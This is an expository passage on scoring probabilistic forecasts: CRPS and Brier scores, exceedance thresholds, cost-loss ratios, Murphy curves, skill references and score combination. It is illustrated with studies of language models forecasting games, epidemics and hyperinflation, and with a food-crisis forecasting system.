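The worst errors came from the models' upper quantiles. More capable models detected accelerating growth better and raised their upper quantiles to match. A series that grows by 5% a day for 210 days ends about 28,000 times as large, while one that adds 5% of its starting value each day ends 11.5 times as large. When an epidemic peaked or a civilization lost a war, a quantile based on continued exponential growth could be too high by an enormous factor.

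The CRPS can also be written as an average of the losses at each quantile. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 times the distance to the outcome if the outcome is higher, and 0.1 times the distance if it is lower. On the four game quantities, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210.

A model can do better than another in most cases and worse on average. In an invented example, ten series all end at 1,000. Model A puts its 90th percentile at 800 every time and has a loss of 180 on each series. Model B puts it at 1,200 in nine series, for a loss of 20 each, and at 100,000 in the tenth, for a loss of 9,900. Model B's average loss is 1,008, more than five times model A's. Yet at a threshold of 900, model B has the better Brier score in all ten series. Every series exceeds 900, and model B gives that event a probability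 above 0.1, while model A gives it less.

The published quantiles fit this pattern. An outcome should stay below a calibrated 90th percentile 90% of the time. For the average model, the outcome did so in only 61% of cases on the four game quantities at the longest horizon, and in 21% of measles cases at 16 weeks. The upper quantiles were mostly too low, though more capable models came closer to the correct rate. Merrill and colleagues attribute the worse CRPS to overshoots in ordinary cases, where outcomes stayed low. But the average model's 90th percentile was above the outcome in only about a fifth of measles cases, so a minority of very large overshoots explains the measles result better than general overprediction does.

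### Controls and limits

Merrill and colleagues tested their explanation on 50 simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health intervention. The correlation was −0.62 for these epidemics and +0.61 for series that grew in a straight line and then dropped suddenly, so a sudden drop alone does not cause the reversal. They did not test growth that kept accelerating. For real influenza epidemics, which surged less than measles, the correlation was +0.14, indistinguishable from zero.

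The result does not depend on one company's models. Keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 release families strengthened the Freeciv correlation at 210 turns from −0.42 to −0.68. In two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made the CRPS on the simulated epidemics more than ten times worse in 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. For the smaller model, the median CRPS rose only from about 190 to 230, but a few runaway extrapolations evidently raised the mean from 26,000 to about 10²².

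Telling the models the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but identifying the hyperinflations for them made no difference. In a forecast of late-1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them, but its median still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

The choice of series weakens some of the evidence. Merrill and colleagues picked the COVID-19, house-price and hyperinflation series because growth in them had stopped. This is a version of the forecaster's dilemma, since a forecast that assigns a reasonable probability to continued growth will look bad if the evaluator keeps only series in which growth stopped. The measles test also kept only sufficiently large outbreaks and used the complete season to place each forecast before the peak, as Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) acknowledge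 in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a later paper with the same title as the benchmark's first description. Merrill and colleagues had presented the measles data as free of this selection problem.

The 95% interval for the Freeciv correlation of −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02. Merrill and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the models but not the games, so it does not measure how much the result would change with other games.

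In the later paper, Lee and colleagues did not find the reversal. They tested 24 models, including several more capable than any in the earlier study, on new Freeciv games. Accuracy on the CRPS correlated with capability at +0.59, and the correlation was positive at every horizon up to 150 turns. The correlation for the Brier score was only +0.18 on yes-or-no questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. It is unclear why the results differ from the earlier study's, because the questions and the scaling of the CRPS also changed, and the longest horizon was shorter. The models' upper quantiles were still too low. At 150 turns, 55.8% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have.

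### Choosing the amount

An evaluator should fix the thresholds before seeing the outcomes. Choosing 38 °C because a heatwave has just peaked at 38.4 °C would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

Pedersen (2026), in *CERES*, sets out an evaluation protocol in advance. CERES is a system that forecasts food crises in 43 countries 90 days ahead, and Pedersen's company sells subscriptions to it. The main event is a classification of Phase 3 (Crisis) or worse on the international scale for food insecurity. The protocol specifies a Brier score after 100 predictions, and a reliability diagram and a CRPS over the ordered phases after 500. Pedersen also commits to keeping every graded prediction on public record.

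The best threshold is usually one at which somebody acts, such as the number of beds in a hospital. If the users' decisions are unknown or differ from place to place, the evaluator can use a percentile of each place's own history. Loveday and Hertneky used the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of six-hour rainfall, which rainfall exceeds about 15 and 1.5 times a year. They note that the exact choice is somewhat subjective, and that percentiles can be calculated for the whole year or for each season. A whole-year percentile picks out the heaviest rain, while a seasonal one also picks out rain that is unusual only for the time of year.

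Fixed and local thresholds each have a drawback. Suppose the temperature passes 35 °C on 120 days a year in a desert city and on two in a coastal city. Always forecasting these frequencies gives an expected Brier score of 0.221 in the desert and 0.005 on the coast, so the average over both cities mostly reflects the desert. Setting each city's threshold at the same local percentile makes the event equally common in both, but the coastal threshold might then be 27 °C, at which nobody needs a warning.

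Several thresholds are better than one because each Brier score measures errors only at its own threshold. One threshold should be a level that matters in ordinary conditions, and at least one should be high enough that a false alarm would have serious consequences. The measles forecasts suggest that it also helps to include one above almost every observed value. If no outcome exceeds it, the Brier score is the average squared probability and the occurrence ratio Q is undefined, but the evaluator can still report that the forecasts implied, say, 12 exceedances and none occurred.

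### The probability at which to act

A user also needs a second kind of threshold, the probability at which to act. Suppose a city can open cooling centres for $2,000 a day. If the temperature passes 35 °C while they are closed, the harm costs $10,000, and opening them prevents all of it. With C as the cost of protection, L as the loss and p as the probability of the event, staying closed has an expected cost of pL. The city should open the centres if

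pL > C, or p > C/L

Here C/L is 0.2. The amount threshold is 35 °C for every user concerned with that event, but the probability threshold depends on the user's C/L. A business that would pay $2,000 to prevent a $4,000 loss should act only when the forecast probability reaches 0.5.

In the running example, Anna correctly forecasts a probability of 0.159, so a city using her forecasts keeps the centres closed, at an average cost of about $1,590 a day. Ben forecasts 0.309, so a city using his forecasts opens them every day and spends $2,000 a day. His overprediction costs the city about $410 a day. The business with a probability threshold of 0.5 loses nothing by using Ben's forecasts, because it does not act on either forecast.

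This rule assumes the loss is the same however far the temperature rises above 35 °C. If the loss grows with the temperature, the user also needs the probabilities at higher thresholds.

### Murphy curves

A Murphy curve shows how well a set of forecasts serves users with every possible cost-loss ratio θ = C/L. A false alarm wastes C. A missed event costs L − C more than protection would have. Dividing both by L and doubling them gives the elementary score that Dimitriadis and colleagues use:

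- 2θ if p > θ and the event does not occur
- 2(1 − θ) if p < θ and the event occurs
- 0 if the user acted correctly

If p equals θ exactly, the score is 2θ(1 − θ). The curve plots the average elementary score against θ, and lower values are better. At θ = 0.5, the curve's height is the share of cases in which the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%.

The area under the curve is the Brier score. If the event does not occur, a forecast of p causes a false alarm for every user with θ below p. If it does occur, every user with θ above p misses it. Adding up the scores in the two cases gives

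∫ 2θ dθ from 0 to p = p²

∫ 2(1 − θ) dθ from p to 1 = (1 − p)²

For a forecast probability p, the Brier score is p² for a non-event and (1 − p)² for an event. It measures the avoidable cost to a population of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The CRPS integrates the Brier score over all amount thresholds.

Ben's extra Brier score comes entirely from users with ratios between 0.159 and 0.309, because only they act differently on his forecasts than on Anna's. At each ratio θ in that range, his expected elementary score is worse by 2(θ − 0.159). Integrating this difference over the range gives (0.309 − 0.159)² = 0.0225, the same penalty as in the proof that the Brier score is proper.

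If one curve lies below another at every θ, the forecast with the lower curve was better for every user in the cases evaluated and has the better average under every proper score. Dimitriadis and colleagues found this for solar flares, where forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat those from the Korean space weather agency at every ratio. If the curves cross, which forecast is better depends on the user.

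Other proper scores weight the ratios differently. The logarithmic score, for example, gives each ratio θ a weight proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so users who act at very low or very high probabilities count for more. This matters for disasters, where someone might reasonably act on a probability of 1%. The Brier score weights all ratios equally, so those below 1% get only a hundredth of the total weight.

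### Skill relative to a reference

The formula for the Brier skill score, 1 − BS/BS_ref, also works for the CRPS and the threshold-weighted CRPS, and the resulting skill score depends heavily on the reference. Lee and colleagues tested language models on games and simulated epidemics. For epidemics without vaccination, 19 of 24 models beat a reference based on how infections had grown in other simulations, but only seven beat one that ran the textbook epidemic equations from the figures in the report the models had read. For amounts in Freeciv games, no model beat a reference based on changes in other games, although the more capable models came closer.

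A reference forecast that is too crude inflates the skill score. In the two-city example, the temperature exceeds 35 °C on 122 of 730 city-days, a base rate of 0.167. Forecasting 0.167 everywhere gives an expected Brier score of 0.139. Forecasting each city's own frequency every day gives 0.113, a skill of 0.19 relative to the first forecast, although it doesn't distinguish hot days from cool ones within either city. Pedersen plans to compare CERES with a single historical frequency for all its regions, which could inflate its skill in the same way.

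Pedersen's back-test of CERES also shows why the reference forecast needs to be scored on the same cases. The back-test covers four severe food crises, all of which occurred, and CERES scored 0.0066. Pedersen lists a score of 0.2275 for a constant forecast of 0.65, which is what that forecast would average if the event happened 65% of the time. On these four cases it would have scored 0.35² = 0.1225, and a constant forecast of 1 would have scored a perfect 0. Pedersen describes the back-test as only a sanity check.

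For record-breaking events, the distribution of past values is a poor reference because it gives a new record a probability of zero. Even in an unchanging climate, this July's hottest day has a 1 in 40 chance of being hotter than any day in the previous 39 Julys, and warming raises that chance. A forecaster who knew only how often records are broken would show positive skill against this reference. A better reference extends the historical distribution beyond the largest observed value, ideally allowing for the trend, or uses the frequency of new records in an earlier test period.

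### Combining scores

An evaluator who wants one number can add proper scores together. For scores S₁ and S₂ with fixed positive weights a and b, the expected total is

E[aS₁ + bS₂] = aE[S₁] + bE[S₂]

Reporting the truth minimizes each term, so it also minimizes the total. The sum is therefore proper, and strictly proper if either score is. As with the threshold-weighted CRPS, the evaluator has to fix the weights before seeing the outcomes.

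The weights can decide the winner. Suppose an evaluator adds w times the Brier score at 35 °C to the CRPS.

| Weight w | Anna's expected total | Ben's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C (CRPS only) | 1.40 °C | 1.31 °C |
| 2 °C | 1.66 °C | 1.62 °C |
| 6 °C | 2.20 °C | 2.25 °C |

Ben scores better if the weight w is below about 3.7 °C, and Anna does if it is above. The weight is in degrees so that the two terms can be added. A weight of 6 °C makes this one threshold count as much as an ordinary 6 °C range of thresholds. Statistics can't determine whether that weight is right, because it depends on how much harm a wrong probability at 35 °C causes compared with errors at other temperatures.

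Using equal weights is also a choice. Lee and colleagues combined nine scores with equal weights, after taking logarithms to reduce the effect of their different scales. The scores' standard deviations across models still ranged from 0.15 to 0.89, so some scores influenced the ranking far more than others.

### What to report

A report that gives both kinds of score needs a few further measures to explain them.

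| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS or another continuous score | Accuracy over the whole range of amounts | Which amounts the errors concern |
| Brier score at each stated threshold | Accuracy of the exceedance probability | Errors in how far the amount goes past the threshold |
| Q, with forecast and observed event counts | Direction of the total error | Errors that cancel |
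| Miscalibration term, with a reliability diagram | Mismatch between probabilities and frequencies | Whether the forecasts separate risky cases from safe ones |
| Discrimination term | How well the forecasts separate those cases | Probabilities that are all too high or too low |

The event counts show how much evidence there is. A Q of 2 could mean the forecasts implied 4 events and 2 occurred, or they implied 4,000 and 2,000 occurred.

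To estimate the uncertainty of a comparison between two forecasts, the evaluator should use the difference between their scores in each case. Hard cases tend to be hard for both forecasts, and subtraction removes much of that shared variation. Suppose each forecast's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across cases, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.95. Over 1,000 independent cases, the difference between the average scores has a standard error of 0.003. Treating the two sets as uncorrelated would give 0.013.

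The cases are often not independent. If the 1,000 cases came from 50 heatwaves, and the difference was the same throughout each heatwave, there would effectively be only 50 observations. The standard error would again be 0.013, which cancels the gain from pairing. Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole heatwaves, weeks or seasons. For their measles quantiles, Lee and colleagues resampled the 35 years in which the seasons began, keeping all the states in a season together.

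### One headline score or several

Forecasting contests and leaderboards need a single number, as Dimitriadis and colleagues acknowledge. If the score is announced in advance, forecasters know what to aim for and can't pick a favorable measure afterwards. With ten independent measures and a 5% chance of a false positive on each, a system that is no better than its rival has a 40% chance of showing at least one "significant" difference. Training a model also requires a single quantity to minimize.

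The objection to a single score is that it imposes one set of weights on everyone. Loveday and Hertneky argue that no single metric can cover all the ways people use weather models. A contest can address this while still ranking entrants on one proper score, fixed in advance, by also publishing the thresholds, event counts and other measures for each entrant. Publishing the forecasts too would let users apply their own weights.

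A single total can also hide opposite rankings. Lee and colleagues asked 24 models about two sets of Freeciv events, one with true probabilities between 5 and 95% and the other with true probabilities of at most 5%. The models' rankings on the two sets had a correlation of −0.70. Models that gave low probabilities to everything did well on the rare events and badly on the others. An average over both sets would put such a model near the middle, although it would be among the best choices for a user who needs forecasts of rare events and among the worst for a user who needs forecasts of the others.
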